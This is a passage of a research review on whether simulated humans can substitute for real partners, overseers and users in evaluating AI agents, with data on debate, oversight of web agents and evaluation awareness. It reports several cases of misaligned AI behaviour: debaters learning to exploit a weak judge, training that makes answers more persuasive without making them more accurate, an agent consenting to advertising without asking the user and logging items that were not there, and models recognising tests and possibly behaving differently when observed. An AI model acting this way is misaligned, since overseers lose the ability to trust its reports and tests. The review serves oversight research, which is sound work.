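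In this study, people gave some of their highest ratings to learning agents designed to rely on the facts of the game rather than on private conventions, so the dislike people showed in 2021 was not a reaction to learning agents in general. The earlier learning agent also did less badly this time, with ratings comparable to a rule-based bot's.

Simulation may be most useful here for finding obvious blunders. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed the agent playing a card, 43% were for a card the agent could already have identified as unplayable. A developer can count such moves without recruiting anyone, but how much each one matters is harder to determine. Siu and colleagues estimate that when an agent discards a card it could have identified as playable one percentage point more often, this lowers its rating by 9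 of 35 points. However, apart from the random agent, the agents differed by only about half a percentage point in how often they did this.

People also care how an agent earns its points. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and agents caught moving targets for a shared score, with no simulated partners. One agent ignored the person's plans and often took targets the person was already chasing. When there were few targets, its teams had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons with other agents. They chose a more considerate agent 65% of the time, and its teams scored nearly as high. People's choices depended little on either player's own score. They preferred agents whose score was close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that took fewer of the targets they were chasing. Judging agents only by their team score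 with simulated partners would favour the agent that people liked least.

### Colleagues in a shared workspace

Language models can also play colleagues who share files, tools and messages with an agent. In 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced Collaborative Gym, a workspace for such studies where participants can act without taking turns. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports that Shao and colleagues found that Collaborative Gym's simulated collaborators reproduce key patterns in the behaviour of real participants.

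Kotalwar et al. used this workspace to study whether simulated colleagues help an agent analyse archaeological data. In one task, the team had to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. The agent worked alone, with a simulated data specialist, with a simulated researcher, or with both. Before starting, some teams also wrote a shared record of who knew what and decided which of the agent's actions would need a particular colleague's approval. The table shows average performance, from 0 to 1, over 38 tasks with three runs each.

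| Team | No extra structure | Shared record and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The standard errors range from 0.05 to 0.07, so the only difference that stands out is between the two versions of the three-member team. There is a possible reason in the conversation logs. In the task about houses and daggers, both simulated colleagues on the team without extra structure contributed, but nobody checked the agent's method, and the final answer used a wrong criterion. The team with extra structure checked the choice of data and the calculation before writing its answer.

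It is also a plausible account of how real teams fail, but the study included no people, so it can't show whether the ranking or the scores would carry over. The same language model played every participant, and the two colleagues differed from the agent mainly in what they were told to pay attention to. A real archaeologist would know things the agent doesn't, so adding one could help much more than adding the simulated researcher did. Real colleagues would also notice the burden of the extra structure, which raised the number of messages in the three-member team from about 6 to 18 per session.

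The evidence from Collaborative Gym doesn't settle whether simulated partners predict how well an agent works alongside people. Simulated colleagues can talk and divide up work much as people do, but a rule that improves the simulated colleagues' results may still slow real people down. Kotalwar and colleagues recommend using simulation to find promising ideas before testing them with people.

### A partner who has not chosen the soup

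The partners in fictitious co-play differ in skill and in the direction they walk, but all were trained to earn points for the same soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer what people want.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure of cooperation in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A player who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions anyway, and the mixed soups score nothing. No training partner favored tomatoes, so q in the earlier formula was 0 and training did not reward the agent for detecting such a player. The paper proposes adding training partners with different preferences, even if those preferences earn fewer points.

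Training with simulated partners who have fixed preferences helps an agent work with a person who has already decided what she wants. Suppose half the training partners want onion soup and half want tomato soup, and each picks up the preferred ingredient first 95% of the time. When a new partner picks up a tomato, the agent will be 95% sure that she wants tomato soup. But if she is undecided and took the tomato because it was nearer, her choice isn't evidence of a preference. The agent may still start filling the pot with tomatoes, and because a mixed soup is worthless, she then has a good reason to add tomatoes too. The team delivers tomato soup, so the agent's guess looks correct even though she hadn't decided when the agent made it.

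Training partners who switch soups at random would teach the agent to wait longer before committing to a soup, just as partners who walk in different directions teach it to watch. They wouldn't teach the agent that its own actions can influence a human partner's decisions, because their switches don't depend on what it does.

A related problem is deciding when to take a partner's suggestions. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train language models to follow good suggestions and resist misleading ones. In one puzzle, the team sees the cards U, S, 8 and 9 and must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9. If the partner suggests turning over 8, the agent should ignore the advice, because the rule doesn't restrict what is behind an even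 number. Training penalizes large differences between the agent's reply and the reply it would give if told that the suggestion wouldn't help. The reward for solving the task still gives the agent a reason to use good advice.

This makes the simulated partner more realistic in one respect, since people do give bad advice. But the card puzzle has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, whereas a cook can change the goal. If she says "let's make tomato soup after all", an agent that judges her suggestion by whether it helps with the onion soup will treat it as a mistake.

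## Do simulated overseers show how human oversight would go?

An overseer decides whether to accept what an AI system has done, for example by choosing between two answers, checking a report or approving a purchase. The system often has more relevant information than the overseer. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and many of their experiments use a language model in place of the human overseer.

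### Why the judge is often a weaker model

Many of these experiments test debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

To test whether debate helps, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who doesn't know those answers. They can't easily tell what a person already knows, but they can put a model at a known disadvantage. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe several ways to do this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Researchers have hidden a text from the judge but not the debaters, used a smaller model as the judge, or let only the debaters reason at length. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave only the debaters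 a calculator. Researchers can also question models far more quickly than people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

An influential 2024 study by Khan and colleagues had both people and models judge debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped both kinds of judge, so the results from the model judges correctly predicted the direction of the human result. The human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

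Kenton and colleagues used only weak models as judges, but tested them on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models fine-tuned to answer questions directly. If so, the result may not apply to people, who are used to hearing two sides of an argument.

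### The same score from different decisions

Rahman and colleagues compared people and models on 121 true or false claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person gave a first verdict, questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and gave a final verdict. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o consultant argued for one side. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

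Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Models then judged the claims in the same way. Some played a persona with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
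| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Without a persona, GPT-4o matched people's average almost exactly, but it gave the same verdict as the human judge only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree 58% of the time (both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%). GPT-4o agreed with people about 10 percentage points more often than that.

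In debate, GPT-4o with a persona agreed with the person it represented 66.1% of the time. Because the persona made the model more accurate, agreement would have been about 61% even if its errors were unrelated to the person's, so the excess was only about 5 points. The persona therefore made GPT-4o a better judge without making it a better imitation of the person. Personas were more useful in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

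Rahman and colleagues see the accuracy of the persona-based judges as a sign that such models could supervise AI systems. That may be right, but supervising AI systems is different from predicting how people would judge. A simulated overseer that scores 78.5% when people score 70.1% overestimates human accuracy by about 8 points.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. A person who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy towards them. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

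The researchers had some models judge with no assigned belief. For others, the prompt assigned a true general belief in half of the cases and a false one in the rest.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no assigned belief | 91.8% | 91.3% |
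| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2, assigned beliefs | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, assigned beliefs | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned beliefs | 50.3% | 60.1% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but has mixed effects on weaker models. The models without assigned beliefs are a poor test of this because they had probably learned many of the facts in training. They were already far more accurate than people and had little room to improve. People started below 50% accuracy, so the false statements must have been persuasive. The researchers wrote all the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

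Assigning beliefs brought the models' starting accuracy closer to people's, but artificially. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned the true belief and 13% when assigned the false one. After the debate, its accuracy with the false belief fell to 8%. The prompt told it to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions. In an earlier study that used only a model as judge, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), they warned that such a judge may not replicate human judgement where prior beliefs matter.

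The prediction would also have depended on the model. A researcher who used Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs would have expected debate to help people, while one who used Claude Sonnet 4 would have expected no benefit.

Carro and colleagues found their largest gain in human accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when they combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. Most of this gain came from the debate itself, since individual verdicts from largely the same people were right 61.3% of the time. With the same kind of vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 55.3%, which was not statistically significant. A vote can correct errors only if the voters make different ones, and copies of one model that share a false belief tend to make the same errors.

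### Checking an AI that is usually right

In consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time. Real overseers will more often check a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with human participants.

In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then again after talking to GPT-3.5, which they knew was correct most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

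People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer.

Overall accuracy doesn't show what the participants contributed. Each of the 192 participants saw one case in which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) still got it right. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. The table compares them with two possible scripted overseers.

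| Overseer | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always approves | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Script that looks up the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People in the first study | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |

Compared with the script that always approves, people accepted about 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 13 fewer right ones. People are the better overseers if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

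Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a related criticism of judging oversight by accuracy. If an AI system usually tells the truth, a judge who believes everything will score well, although there is no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much the judge rewards honesty:

score = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is how strongly the judge believes the system when it argues for the true answer, and p(false) is the same measure for the false answer. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the score is 0, because lying works as well as telling the truth. Debate scored highest in the paper's small trial with 100 school maths questions, but the only judge was GPT-4o-mini.

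Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study sometimes caught the model out. In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, combined its replies to different questions, or both. A script that only approves or rejects a finished answer cannot question the model in this way.

Before the conversation, half of the participants had also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate than the others overall, but they did better when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with model judges, but those judges were also less accurate when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that drop in accuracy in people, so the results with model judges had predicted only part of the human result.

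The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The half of the freelancers who also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%.

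Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They think people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

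This explanation is plausible, but the web pages people found may also have supported the wrong answers. Testing which explanation is right would require a large group to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and the group of ten was too small and not randomly assigned. A script that looks up the answer cannot show confirmation bias. Researchers have observed the bias in language models, so a model judge can show it, but its strength may differ from people's.

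### When the AI is rewarded for approval

An overseer's mistakes become more serious if developers train the AI system on the overseer's approval. Suppose a system answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. A person approves 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, or 65 in total. Training might then make the answers more convincing without making them more accurate, so the person approves 55 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 65 to 85, but the system still gets 60 right.

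A script that looks up the right answer would approve 60 answers both times, because it approves more answers only when more are right. A developer who used it to test this kind of training would therefore never see the problem.

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback unintentionally rewarded answers that looked good but were misleading. Their own consultancy sessions show that a system can win approval by arguing for a wrong answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and the judge ended with the wrong answer in about half of them. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, changing the judge's mind in 75% of the sessions where the judge started with the wrong one.

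According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

A model judge can reveal such a problem, unlike a script with the answers. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study that trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. The system became more accurate at maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. This shows that systems can learn to exploit an overseer's weaknesses during training, but not which weaknesses they would find in people, who may be fooled by different things.

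### Watching an agent work

Judging an answer is simpler than supervising an agent that clicks through websites or edits files. The agent's overseer may have to search a long record of its actions for one wrong step and decide during the task whether to interrupt.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan, can take over the browser at any time, and must approve actions that can't be undone. The participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a restaurant order, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

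Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In the failed pizza order, the agent had also added garlic puffs and fries. According to its log, it had added three items, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

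In a later study with another 12 people, the researchers tested a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right, which is a large difference, though the study was small. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

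Participants' idea of a correct result also changed as they worked. One noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. In the recipe task, three runs produced reasonable results that left out some of the recipes originally requested. A script that compared the results with the original request would have rejected all three.

People also differ from scripts in how they pay attention. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed the work only after the agent had finished, while others followed the steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. If an agent went wrong, letting it continue could spread the error, but restarting would throw away good work. A simulated overseer that checks every step as it happens and loses nothing by stopping the agent is not a realistic model of these users.

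People may also make the right decision for a reason unrelated to the risk. In the privacy experiment described earlier, 52% of participants preferred their own message to the agent's, which contained private information. But Zhang and colleagues found that only 28.3% of participants both kept their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others kept theirs for reasons such as its personal tone, and some of them might have approved a warmer message that leaked the same information. A simulated overseer that rejects the agent's message because of the leak would reject the warmer message too.

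*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, people, and people supervising agents against 16 kinds of manipulative website design, such as boxes ticked in advance and information that appears only late in a purchase. The agents often failed to notice the manipulation, and even when they noticed it, they put finishing the task first. People gave in out of habit or because they took mental shortcuts.

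Agents avoided more of the manipulative designs when people supervised them. But supervising narrowed people's attention and demanded more mental effort, and the human-agent teams still fell for some of the designs. A model that replaced the supervisor might also miss different things than a person would, because many agents read a page's underlying code or work from screenshots, while people are drawn to whatever stands out visually.

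In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent based on GPT-4o agreed to personalized advertising while subscribing to a content creator, because it wrongly believed the subscription required it. The agent never asked the user for confirmation, so a script that only answers permission requests could not have prevented the mistake. A person watching the screen might have seen the consent box and taken over.

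### Too careful or not observant enough

A scripted overseer can make an oversight scheme look better or worse than it would be with people, and the same script can do both. If it always rejects harmful actions, it makes the scheme look better, because people get tired, trust a plausible log or look only at the final result. If it checks only for the errors its author listed, it may make the scheme look worse, because people sometimes notice things the author didn't think of.

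Suppose the trip-booking agent has found a flight and asks the traveller to approve the payment. The website has added 30 dollars of insurance through a pre-ticked box, and the flight lands at an airport two hours from the city. A script that always approves lets both problems through. A script that compares the payment with a list of permitted purchases always catches the insurance, but it accepts the airport if its author listed only the date, price and seat. A real traveller may miss the insurance because the total is still under her budget, but reject the booking because she recognizes the airport's name.

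Developers could run a test with one script that approves everything and another that rejects only the errors it was written to detect, and expect the result with people to fall in between. This works for those errors, since people will catch somewhere between none and all of them. It doesn't work for overall accuracy, because people may also reject right answers, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did when they scored below the script that always approves. It also doesn't work for the airport error, which neither script would catch.

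## How can one tell whether a simulated human is good enough?

Before replacing the traveller with a simulated one, a researcher should check the substitute, most obviously by comparing it with real people. The researcher also has to check the scores used in the comparison, because they may not reflect serious faults. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its customer is simulated.

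### Matching a group and matching a person

A simulator that matches a group well can match fewer of its individuals than a simulator that matches the group badly. Suppose 60% of travellers want an aisle seat and 40% want a window. A simulator that assigns these preferences at random in the same proportions matches the group exactly but, on average, only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulator that always requests the aisle matches 60% of individuals, but an agent tested with it would never be tested on a request for a window.

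Matching individuals is also hard because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone says yes to a question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulator with exactly her tendencies would also match her 82% of the time. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice and treat how often their answers agree as the ceiling for a simulator.

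A simulator can score above the ceiling. One that always said yes would match her 90% of the time, more often than she matches herself, because it leaves out her occasional no. A score above the ceiling may therefore mean that the simulator is too consistent.

### Interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI program interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

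In the original 2024 version of the study, these simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports about 70% for simulations given only demographic details, such as age and sex.

The 85% is the share of answers the simulations got right divided by the rate at which people agreed with themselves. A revised version of the study, which uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, reports the raw figures for 150 questions. The last column divides each figure by that rate of self-agreement.

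| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer | Relative to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The relative figures make the model look better than it is, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. From that baseline, the interview closes half of the gap to the ceiling, and adding survey answers closes two thirds. This gain is substantial and may not require two hours of interviewing, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

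The gain did not extend to the games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave a typical error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. The model also remained too rational: it chose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did. An interview with a traveller may therefore help predict her opinions without helping predict which flight she will buy.

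Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a simulated human built from one person's recorded data. Researchers can build twins of more than 2,000 people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of their answers to over 500 questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a first test by Toubia and colleagues (2025), the twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. But that test did not include simpler simulators for comparison.

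In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and putting the same questions to their twins. To measure accuracy, they divided the average difference between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each question, which is high if people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

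| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' raw accuracy was no worse than the 72% in the first test, but a model with no information about the person did nearly as well. Adding the person's 500 answers to the demographic details made no significant difference to accuracy. It raised the correlation, but the correlation was still weak. The twins were more useful as a group. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as good an estimate as the average answer of ten people.

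Both this study and that of Park and colleagues found that demographic details do little to capture an individual, though their results seem to contradict each other. In the revised interview study, a model given only those details agreed with a generic model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so it was closer to the person than to the generic model.

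The interviews may have succeeded because the researchers used them to predict general attitudes from other information about a person's life and attitudes. Peng and colleagues tested a wider range of new situations and got a weaker result. An AI agent's customer is usually in a new situation too, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to how accurate simulated customers are.

Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulation's resemblance to people in one setting never guarantees resemblance in another. They cite a study of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, which a researcher who checked only well-known effects would have missed. Their alternative, covered in the next section, is to correct simulated results statistically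 with some human data.

### Would the scores notice a bad simulator?

Surveys and single choices also leave out conversation. To judge a simulated user in conversation, researchers use suites of automatic scores for things like writing style and consistency. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores fall when a simulator gets worse. (This is a different group from the one that created the User-Sim Index.)

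The researchers started with real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games. A language model read each session and wrote a profile of the user, including their goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. A simulated user with this profile then worked with a new agent, starting from the real user's opening message. For comparison, they repeated these conversations with ten deliberate defects, one at a time.

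They adapted three existing suites to these conversations: SimulatorArena's, described earlier, and two from 2026, VISTA and SWE-Together. A suite detected a defect if at least one of its scores was reliably lower than for the unmodified simulator.

| Defect | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | excuses one agent's errors and praises it more | no | no | no |
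| Lasting dissatisfaction | stays critical because the original agent annoyed the person | yes | yes | yes |
| Approving broken work | accepts work with errors or missing parts | yes | no | no |
| Stopping early | leaves after about half as many turns as the person | no | no | yes |
| Front-loading | states every requirement in the first two messages | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed goal | asks for a plausible alternative | no | yes | no |
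| Forgotten requirements | keeps only those in the opening message | no | no | yes |
| Changed manner | writes in a contrasting style | yes | no | yes |
| Debugging for the agent | diagnoses faults and proposes fixes | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed language | switches language after the opening message | yes | yes | no |
| **Total detected** | | **6** | **5** | **6** |

Approving broken work is an extreme form of compliance, and the suites detected it poorly. SimulatorArena's suite detected it only through its writing-style score, while its interaction rating rose. All three suites gave higher combined scores to simulated users who approved broken work than to unmodified ones. In matched pairs of conversations, the unmodified user scored higher only 29% to 37% of the time, depending on the suite. When groups of 100 conversations were compared, the approving group scored higher almost every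 time.

One reason is that the adapted version of SWE-Together treats a user's corrections as a bad sign, and the approving users made about seven fewer corrections per conversation. A developer who chose simulators by such a score would favor compliant ones.

Human judgement was not a reliable alternative. When people compared an unmodified conversation with a defective one, they identified the defective one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did no better than guessing when the defect was front-loading. Similarly, *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers did not systematically prefer real testimony to a simulated witness's. It cautions that plausible individual answers don't establish that a witness behaves realistically over a whole examination.

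### A suite that detects all ten defects

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a suite of their own, which measures simulators at three levels.

- **Ranking of agents:** a language model labels the simulated user's reactions, and each session gets a satisfaction total of acceptances + stop − corrections − rejections. Four acceptances, one correction and a normal ending give 4. After adjusting for the number of reactions, the researchers rank the agents and compare this ranking with one based on real users' reactions.
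- **Population:** the suite compares simulated and real users as groups. One measure is how much more often users respond negatively after an agent's error than at other times. For a user who approves everything, the difference is zero.
- **Individual:** the suite checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

This suite detected all ten defects. But the same researchers designed both the defects and the suite, so defects chosen by someone else would be a fairer test. A defect also counted as detected if any one score fell, which favours a suite with many scores.

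The researchers report weaknesses in the suite. Stopping conversations early raised the population scores, because the unmodified simulator talked for longer than real people and shorter conversations were closer to theirs. Groups in which half of the simulated users approved broken work also usually had higher population scores than groups in which none did. Perhaps the unmodified users were too critical, and adding uncritical ones improved the average.

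Detecting a defect across many conversations is also easier than identifying which individual conversations are defective. With the suite's best score for identifying them, excluding 95% of the defective conversations meant also excluding 90% of the unmodified ones.

An example that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues present as a success shows a more basic problem. A real user wanted to start a video channel but had no topic. The user rejected the agent's first suggestion, then accepted "Alternate History and Future Worlds". In a new conversation, the simulated user chose a channel about digital mysteries instead. The simulated user received full marks for keeping to the goal under VISTA and SWE-Together, but a major departure under the new suite.

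But the real user formed this preference during the conversation and might well have chosen digital mysteries after hearing different suggestions. The suite requires the simulated user to want the same topic, so it counts forming a different preference during the conversation as an error.

The profiles can contain a similar mistake. In another session, the user asked for accurate speech models that would run on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two. The profile listed those two models as the user's requirements. A simulated user with this profile might demand them from the next agent, even though the real user never asked for them by name.

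The ten defects don't include an inability to change one's mind. The unmodified simulator also works from a fixed profile, so the experiment can't show whether any suite would detect that fault.

### Six simulators and no overall winner

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions involving 348 people and 23 languages. Three use the researchers' profiles with different language models, two follow the designs of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the sixth, MIMESIS-9B, is a model trained to play users. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

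| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the agents most accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulators put 30 and 26 pairs in the right order, respectively. A difference of four pairs could easily be due to chance. The right order is also uncertain, because a language model judged from the transcripts how satisfied the real users were.

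One example suggests why ranking agents is difficult. A simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images, while another only gave instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user, which had not been made deliberately defective, called both results "perfect".

As with the User-Sim Index, whether a simulator is good enough depends on what it is used for. A developer choosing between agents should therefore look at the ranking score rather than the overall score.

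### Can the agent tell that the user is simulated?

A simulated traveller might pass all these tests and still distort a study if the agent recognizes that it is simulated. Researchers have mostly studied evaluation awareness, a model's broader ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) investigates how models distinguish tests from real use.

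*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and often understood their exact purpose. It also notes that an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested while looking for information in a text.

Models may also hold information about whether they are being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. At its best layer, every classifier scored above 0.7, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it.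 Another group has created *EvalDetectBench* (2026) to measure evaluation awareness in the most advanced models.

An agent can recognize a test without recognizing that the user is simulated. It might notice that a shop's database looks artificial even when a real participant is typing. In an otherwise realistic task, a simulated user's writing could reveal that the user is simulated. The specialized detection program mentioned earlier easily recognized GPT-4o's user messages, but this doesn't show that agents notice the same signs.

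Test results could be misleading if agents recognize simulated customers and treat them differently from real ones. Suppose an agent asks permission before spending money 95% of the time when it thinks the customer is simulated, and 80% when it thinks the customer is real. If it recognizes 70% of simulated customers and mistakes 20% of real ones for simulated, it will ask permission 90.5% of the time in the test but only 83% of the time with real customers.

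This would be especially serious in automated safety audits that use simulated users to look for harmful behaviour, such as those run with Anthropic's tool Petri. The opposite effect is also possible, since an agent might take less care if it believes nobody can be hurt.

The evidence above shows that models can recognize some tests and sometimes mention it. It is still conjecture that an agent has treated a simulated user differently because it recognized that the user was simulated. The comparisons on τ-bench can't settle this, because agents could have had higher success rates with simulated customers simply because those customers were easier to deal with.

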